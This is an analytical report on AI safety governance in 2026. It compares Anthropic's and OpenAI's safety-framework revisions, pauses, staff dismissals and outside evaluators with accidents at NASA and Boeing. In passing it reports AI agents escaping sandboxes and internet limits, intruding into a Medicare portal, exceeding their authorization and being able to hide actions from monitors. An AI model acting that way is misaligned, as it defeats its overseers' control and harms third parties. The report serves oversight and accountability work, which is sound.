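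Some clauses of version 3.0 require more of Anthropic than before. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and get a public outside review if it heavily redacts a report on its most capable models. If its case for going ahead depends largely on rivals posing similar risks, it needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. Overall, the company now has more duties to disclose and fewer duties to stop, and the test points to opposite conclusions about these two changes.

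### How critics read version 3.0

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on, and that this will make future agreements between developers and governments harder. He gives the company credit for admitting it in advance. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

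News reports mostly attribute the revision to competition. The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* mentions pressure from OpenAI, xAI and Google. It also notes that on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models. Those limits belong to a different policy, so the timing may be a coincidence.

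Even if the critics are right, "normalization of deviance" may be the wrong name for Anthropic's change to its standard. Vaughan described people who did not notice how far their standard had moved, whereas Anthropic announced and explained its change, and its rules require the board to approve such changes. If competition was the real reason, Anthropic deliberately accepted more risk, and teaching staff to recognize drift would not have prevented that.

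### Smaller revisions

Some of Anthropic's minor revisions look more like Challenger. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that the delay had done little harm and had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. As at NASA, the organization measurably departed from a written standard, nothing went wrong, and it loosened the standard. The stakes were far lower, and Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. Sedlar and colleagues note that when a departure does no harm, people may conclude, sometimes correctly, that the original standard was too cautious.

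The table lists one or two changes from each minor revision. The third column is a judgement about the wording.

| Version | Change | Effect on the standard | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Looser | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
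| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Little change | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None in the log |
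| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed | The new wording follows the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | New threshold for automated research, and fewer staff entitled to unredacted risk reports | Mostly looser | The threshold was hard to define, and some material is very sensitive |

With version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first put the standard into effect. Anthropic's own deadline explains this timing better than a rival's release would, but Barkett and colleagues' test does not cover a company's own deadlines. NASA's managers were also under pressure from their own launch schedule, regardless of what other countries were doing in space.

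Version 3.3 made the threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another, so each clause needs a close reading. The old threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far worse than Covid-19. The new one is stricter because it covers weapons about as bad as Covid-19. But it applies only if the model can substitute for scarce world-class experts, which is harder than providing significant help.

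Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the third definition of the automated research threshold in less than five months. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI keeps it at the usual pace. AI has then doubled the pace, but this would not count under the July definition because the observed pace has not risen. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace may well stay steady. This is a reasonable argument about the hazard, but the definition it supports also makes the threshold harder to cross.

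Before July, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the unredacted risk reports. Anthropic now promises this access to at least 200 people, and other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. It made the change partly because the company has grown. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so 200 would be just under 4 per cent of them. The change is sensible protection against leaks, but fewer people can now notice if a redaction hides something important.

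### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's record offers less to compare, because OpenAI has revised its framework only once and a single revision cannot show a trend. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* came out in December 2023, and the second version, the *Preparedness Framework*, followed on 15 April 2025.

Version 2 did include a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had put a similar clause in a footnote to its policy in October 2024.

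Fortune (2025) reports that this clause drew criticism. The clause clearly fits the prediction about normalization, but its conditions have some value. Public acknowledgement would attach a date and a stated cause to any change, which the test needs. The condition about stronger safeguards is less reassuring, because a company could meet it with safeguards only slightly better than very poor ones.

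OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. It said it would address these risks through its terms of service and by monitoring the models' use. Fortune points to studies that found chatbots highly persuasive, so OpenAI dropped the requirement while evidence for the capability was growing. But a persuasive model is not necessarily dangerous, and monitoring may catch propaganda better than pre-release tests.

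A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to capabilities at Critical, its highest level. If the original standard is this incomplete, it is hard to say later that the company has departed from it, just as NASA could not have quietly normalized O-ring erosion if it had never specified how much was acceptable.

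### When evidence and competition arrive together

The timing half of the test has a basic problem in a fast-moving industry. Suppose that significant competitive events happen twice a month on average, that significant safety findings or incidents happen once a month, and that both come at random times. The chance that at least one competitive event falls in the 30 days before a given revision is:

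1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86

For safety events, the chance is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent. A revision unrelated to either kind of event would therefore follow both about 55 per cent of the time, and a safety event alone about 9 per cent of the time. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since the first version. By chance, about seven of those revisions would come within a month of a competitive event, so finding seven or eight would be very weak evidence of normalization.

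The direction of the changes is more informative, but only if researchers score restraint and disclosure separately. Anthropic's binding duties to stop have become weaker since 2023, and most of its duties to publish have grown. Safety findings alone can't easily explain this pattern, because the company says that its models have become more capable and their risks harder to rule out. The pattern is easier to explain if competition also mattered, as Anthropic more or less says it did. The test therefore supports the critics on the pause pledge, but it can't settle whether most of the smaller changes were drift or learning.

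Evidence that a company has kept to an inconvenient standard would count against drift. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy in November 2026, shortly before its planned share offering. A company that always changed its thresholds to avoid meeting them would be unlikely to do this just before an offering. The strength of this evidence depends on what the activation required Anthropic to do.

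Better records would make the test more useful, and Anthropic already keeps some. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves old goals in their original wording. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had moderate confidence of success. It reported reaching the goal on 6 October. Anthropic assessed its own success, but readers can at least check that the goal had not changed.

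Public logs usually leave out what happened before the decision. It would help to know who proposed a change, what evidence they had at the time, which proposals the company rejected, and whether a model was about to reach the relevant threshold. A company that did not want to publish these records could give them to an outside reviewer. Researchers could also ask people to rate each clause as stricter or looser without telling them which company wrote it or when, so that their opinion of the company would not affect the score.

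The most useful record might be a comparison of results under the old and new standards. For a year after each revision, a developer could assess its new models under both and publish any case where the results differed. If Anthropic had done this after July 2026, anyone could see whether a model that passed under the new definition of automated research would have crossed the threshold under the old one.

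## Schedule pressure, lost warnings and oversight that depends on the developer

Publishing results under both definitions would show whether a developer had made its standard easier to meet, but not why. Accident investigators usually suspect pressure from a budget or a deadline. Such pressure, lost warnings and weak oversight look like the safest lessons to borrow from older industries, because none of them seems to need a physical hazard. However, most of the evidence on pressure comes from inquiries into single disasters, and an investigator who looks for a tight budget after a crash will usually find one.

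### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines allow a better test because there are many of them and their finances and accidents are on record. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) from the previous year, because a crash can itself wipe out a year's profit. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among the smaller airlines in the group.

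This fits Haddon-Cave's account of how cost-cutting reduced safety work on the Nimrod. But it is only a correlation, and poor managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance. The link is also weaker among bigger airlines, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to companies as rich as the leading AI developers.

In *Perils and Profits* (2013), Peter Madsen compared US airlines' profits with the targets they were probably aiming for. Accidents and lesser incidents were most likely at airlines close to their targets, rather than at those in the worst financial trouble.

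One possible explanation is that delaying maintenance can make up a small profit shortfall but not a large one. Suppose an airline with revenue of $1 billion has a target margin of 5 per cent, and so needs a profit of $50 million. If in November it is heading for $48 million, its managers can close the gap by putting off $2 million of maintenance until January. If it is heading for a loss of $100 million, delaying maintenance won't be enough, and they have to think about selling aircraft or finding a buyer.

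### Competition with plenty of money

Unlike the Ministry of Defence, which had too little money for its work, Boeing had plenty when it developed the 737 MAX, but it had fallen behind Airbus. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. This gave Boeing's managers a reason to play down any new feature that pilots might have to practise using.

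Frontier developers are much more like Boeing than like the ministry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report counted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in California this year, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. More money would have let the ministry keep its engineers. With more money, a frontier developer can hire safety staff too, but it and its rivals can also start training their next models sooner.

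Madsen's finding suggests that developers may make their riskiest decisions when the race with a rival is closest, because their most important target is often a release date. A company that expects to release a model two days before its main rival could lose first place by running a three-day test, while a company a year behind would gain almost nothing by skipping it. Nobody has tested this idea on AI companies.

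### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

Competition does not always stop a developer from pausing, since OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. That pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares its latest models for release.

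The second pause lasted 11 days and followed the incident of 20 September, when a model in training got past its internet limits. OpenAI used the time to have teams of its own agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired what they had found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

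During the second pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it can resist production pressure, because the company acted on its own tests, whereas both pauses followed incidents in which a model had already escaped. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. He objects when they release products with flaws they already know about, because this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. By that standard, OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

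The pauses also rightly put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. In September OpenAI stopped first, and restarting required them to show that the defences had improved, whereas before the Challenger accident engineers had to show that a launch was dangerous.

But OpenAI also decided when they had shown enough. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood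 had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited at most two months longer than planned for a new flagship. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian report, says that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber risk, and that it is the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, but neither measure shows that the new model stays within its authority, which the old one reportedly failed to do.

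At the start of December 2026, OpenAI was training again and selling a model that it considers more dangerous in at least one respect than any it had sold before. Its conduct since August shows that it will accept a delay of weeks when it sees a clear danger. It has not yet faced the harder choice of whether to accept a delay long enough to lose its position to a rival.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a much harsher view. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company "consistently and aggressively moved forward" with testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one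 company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That is a fair objection to blaming OpenAI alone, but it doesn't rule out schedule pressure as a cause, because competitors who are all in a hurry would tend to have the same failures.

### Warnings that get lost and warnings that people withhold

Information can fail to reach the person who needs it by accident or because someone decided to withhold it. At Boeing, both may have happened to the same piece of information.

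The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In 2016 engineers made it more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot who dealt with the FAA about training, found out only that November, in a simulator, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Until then this was a case of structural secrecy, because the engineers' knowledge of the change had not reached the man who had to explain the aircraft to the FAA.

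The FAA officials responsible for training still did not hear about the change until after the first crash. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, the following year. Even with the messages in evidence, it was hard to prove that one person had decided to hide something.

OpenAI's handling of an intrusion into a Medicare portal by its agents also had two stages. The intrusion happened in June 2026, OpenAI knew about it in August, and it told the government in September. The delay from June to August could well be a case of lost information, because a company running enormous numbers of agents may have records that nobody has read. Lost information does not explain the delay from August to September, because the company knew by then.

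The second delay may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was reviewing months of the agents' activity and may have needed time to establish what they had done. By late October it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. Calling the delay concealment would require evidence that somebody chose to keep the government waiting, and the dates alone do not show that.

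Either way, the people running the portal could not look for stolen data or close the hole until they knew about the intrusion. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an intrusion would shorten the second delay, between discovery and reporting, whatever its cause. It would not shorten the first delay, between the intrusion and its discovery, because that depends on the developer reading its records sooner.

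*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, says that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework that favours disclosure "even when significance is uncertain".

Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI points to its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the independent report it commissioned and the organizations it notified. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI could have published a lot about the Hugging Face attack and very little about dozens of other incidents.

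### The three dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that developers are losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies leaking OpenAI's intellectual property, and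 the three researchers wrote in their open letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agrees with the letter about keeping models open to monitoring. It has not said publicly what the researchers did.

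Nobody outside the company can settle this on the available evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and if employees pass them to evaluators without permission, it will be less willing to let evaluators in. But it has offered a similar explanation before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the reported dismissal of two researchers from the superalignment team in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. That could mean the company makes the accusation too readily, or that it has trouble with leaks.

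The case does not fit structural secrecy, because Korbak says he had been raising his concerns for months. The greater danger is that people may withhold later warnings. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry about searches of their personal phones, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report.

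Such fear does most harm when only a few people can see a problem. If ten employees notice a fault and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 97 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10 per cent, that figure falls to 65 per cent. If only two employees notice the fault, it falls from 51 to 19 per cent. Work on whether a model's reasoning can still be monitored is specialized, so the example with two employees is probably more realistic.

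These effects do not depend on OpenAI's motives, since employees who cannot tell which rule their colleagues broke will tend to avoid anything that might break it. The company could reduce the damage without publishing personal details, for example by letting an outside lawyer examine the evidence and state whether the rule was clear and whether OpenAI had applied it consistently.

### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

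The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, so American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturers' employees. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with the agency. From 2009 it authorized Boeing to choose and manage these people itself. By the time of the 737 MAX there were about 1,500 of them, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the arrangement.

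An engineer in this position acts for the FAA when he approves a design, but Boeing pays him and decides on his promotion. When Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA delegated the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and FAA staff never fully understood the more powerful version. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading led MCAS to push a Lion Air flight into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not fixed. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people, and the FAA grounded the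 aircraft three days later.

The FAA had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX from the beginning, but before the first crash it did not know enough to use that power. After the crash it knew more, but still waited because officials judged an interim measure sufficient.

Frontier developers test their own models and answer to no equivalent of the FAA. In that respect, their testers are less independent than Boeing's representatives, who owed a legal duty to a regulator that could revoke their authority. OpenAI describes outside tests as a supplement to the evaluations under its own framework. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an outside review of several developers, but the companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

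Alan Chan of GovAI, quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), says that companies run their models internally before much safety testing and often without safeguards, so the published evaluations may not represent how the models are used. The FAA could at least assume that the aircraft Boeing tested was much the same as the one it would sell.

### Safety teams under a head of research

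In July 2026 OpenAI changed who its safety teams report to. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that his teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls this the second such move in less than two years.

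Chen argues convincingly that removing dangerous material from a model's training data is much easier before training than after, and that a separate safety department may not see a model until its launch date is set.

The drawback is that one executive now answers for both the speed of the research and the checks that might slow it down. If a safety test might delay training, she can settle the matter within her own department, and the chief executive and the board may never learn of the disagreement. The Columbia board found a similar weakness at NASA, where safety staff depended on funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. It wanted an independent authority over technical standards.

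Recent events do not show which structure is better. The July attack on Hugging Face was already under way when Wired reported the change on 10 July. Staff had not acted on the earlier warnings while safety had its own head, so having a separate department evidently did not guarantee a response.

OpenAI could get most of the benefit of both arrangements by keeping its safety engineers inside research and giving someone outside research the authority to refuse a launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay launches since 2024. But such a committee knows mostly what managers choose to show it, so it needs its own sources of information.

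### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators working inside the companies could be such a source. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would have them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong and should hold no equity in the company. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outsiders could publish. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is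 in a tier that needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both set out the agreements' terms, which is itself a good sign.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
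| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; substantive talks with employees who are not pre-approved must involve OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions; anything learned from employees needs its confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

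Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also wants them to be able to interview employees, because "they tell you what you're missing". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise.

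The rule about employees' statements could discourage employees from reporting problems to Apollo. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor often fails, Apollo has to prove it independently or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may publish that, which gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate. But the engineer may expect her managers to wonder who talked, and after the October dismissals she might prefer to say nothing.

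The evaluators compare well with the FAA on expertise. METR had already investigated OpenAI's agents in detail, and Apollo has studied for years how models behave when they know they are being observed. But there are few such organizations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen METR. This allows METR to make valuable comparisons between the two companies, but it would lose a large part of its access if it quarreled with either.

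Money is another weak point. Transluce accepts only computing power, equipment and a workspace from OpenAI, so it has to raise funds elsewhere. Goodfire, the fourth organization in OpenAI's programme, mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers. That work may improve the models, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

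The rights in the table allow their holders to look and to publish, but none lets them stop a training run. The closest is Transluce's right to take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Using that right could delay a release if the committee agreed. It would help much less with a danger that arises before a release is being considered, such as the July escape during an internal test or the September escape during training.

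### The accord and the state laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke the pledge would face embarrassment but no penalty. It also gives no auditor the power to halt anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. If a few pilots on the company's own terms are enough to meet those commitments, the accord requires little access and no particular expertise.

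Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, which is a firmer basis for the duty than a chief executive's promise. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework could approve a company whose framework is too weak, much as QinetiQ supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

California's registry of auditors can make it easier to find out who an auditor is, what qualifies it and whether it has a conflict of interest. The registry does not give auditors access to a developer's transcripts or give anyone authority over a model.

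Auditors in other fields rarely stop work themselves. An accountant who finds a company's books unreliable can refuse to sign them, which puts pressure on the company because lenders and stock exchanges require a signed opinion. An AI audit would put similar pressure on a developer if insurers, large customers or governments refused to deal with developers that lacked one. At present, a developer with a bad audit could keep most of its customers.

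Without waiting for any of this, developers could give evaluators a limited power to stop work. After a model has escaped, for example, a company could promise not to resume training until an outside team has tried to break the repaired defences. If OpenAI had made that promise before September, the pause might have lasted a few weeks instead of 11 days, and an outside team would have checked the repairs before training resumed.
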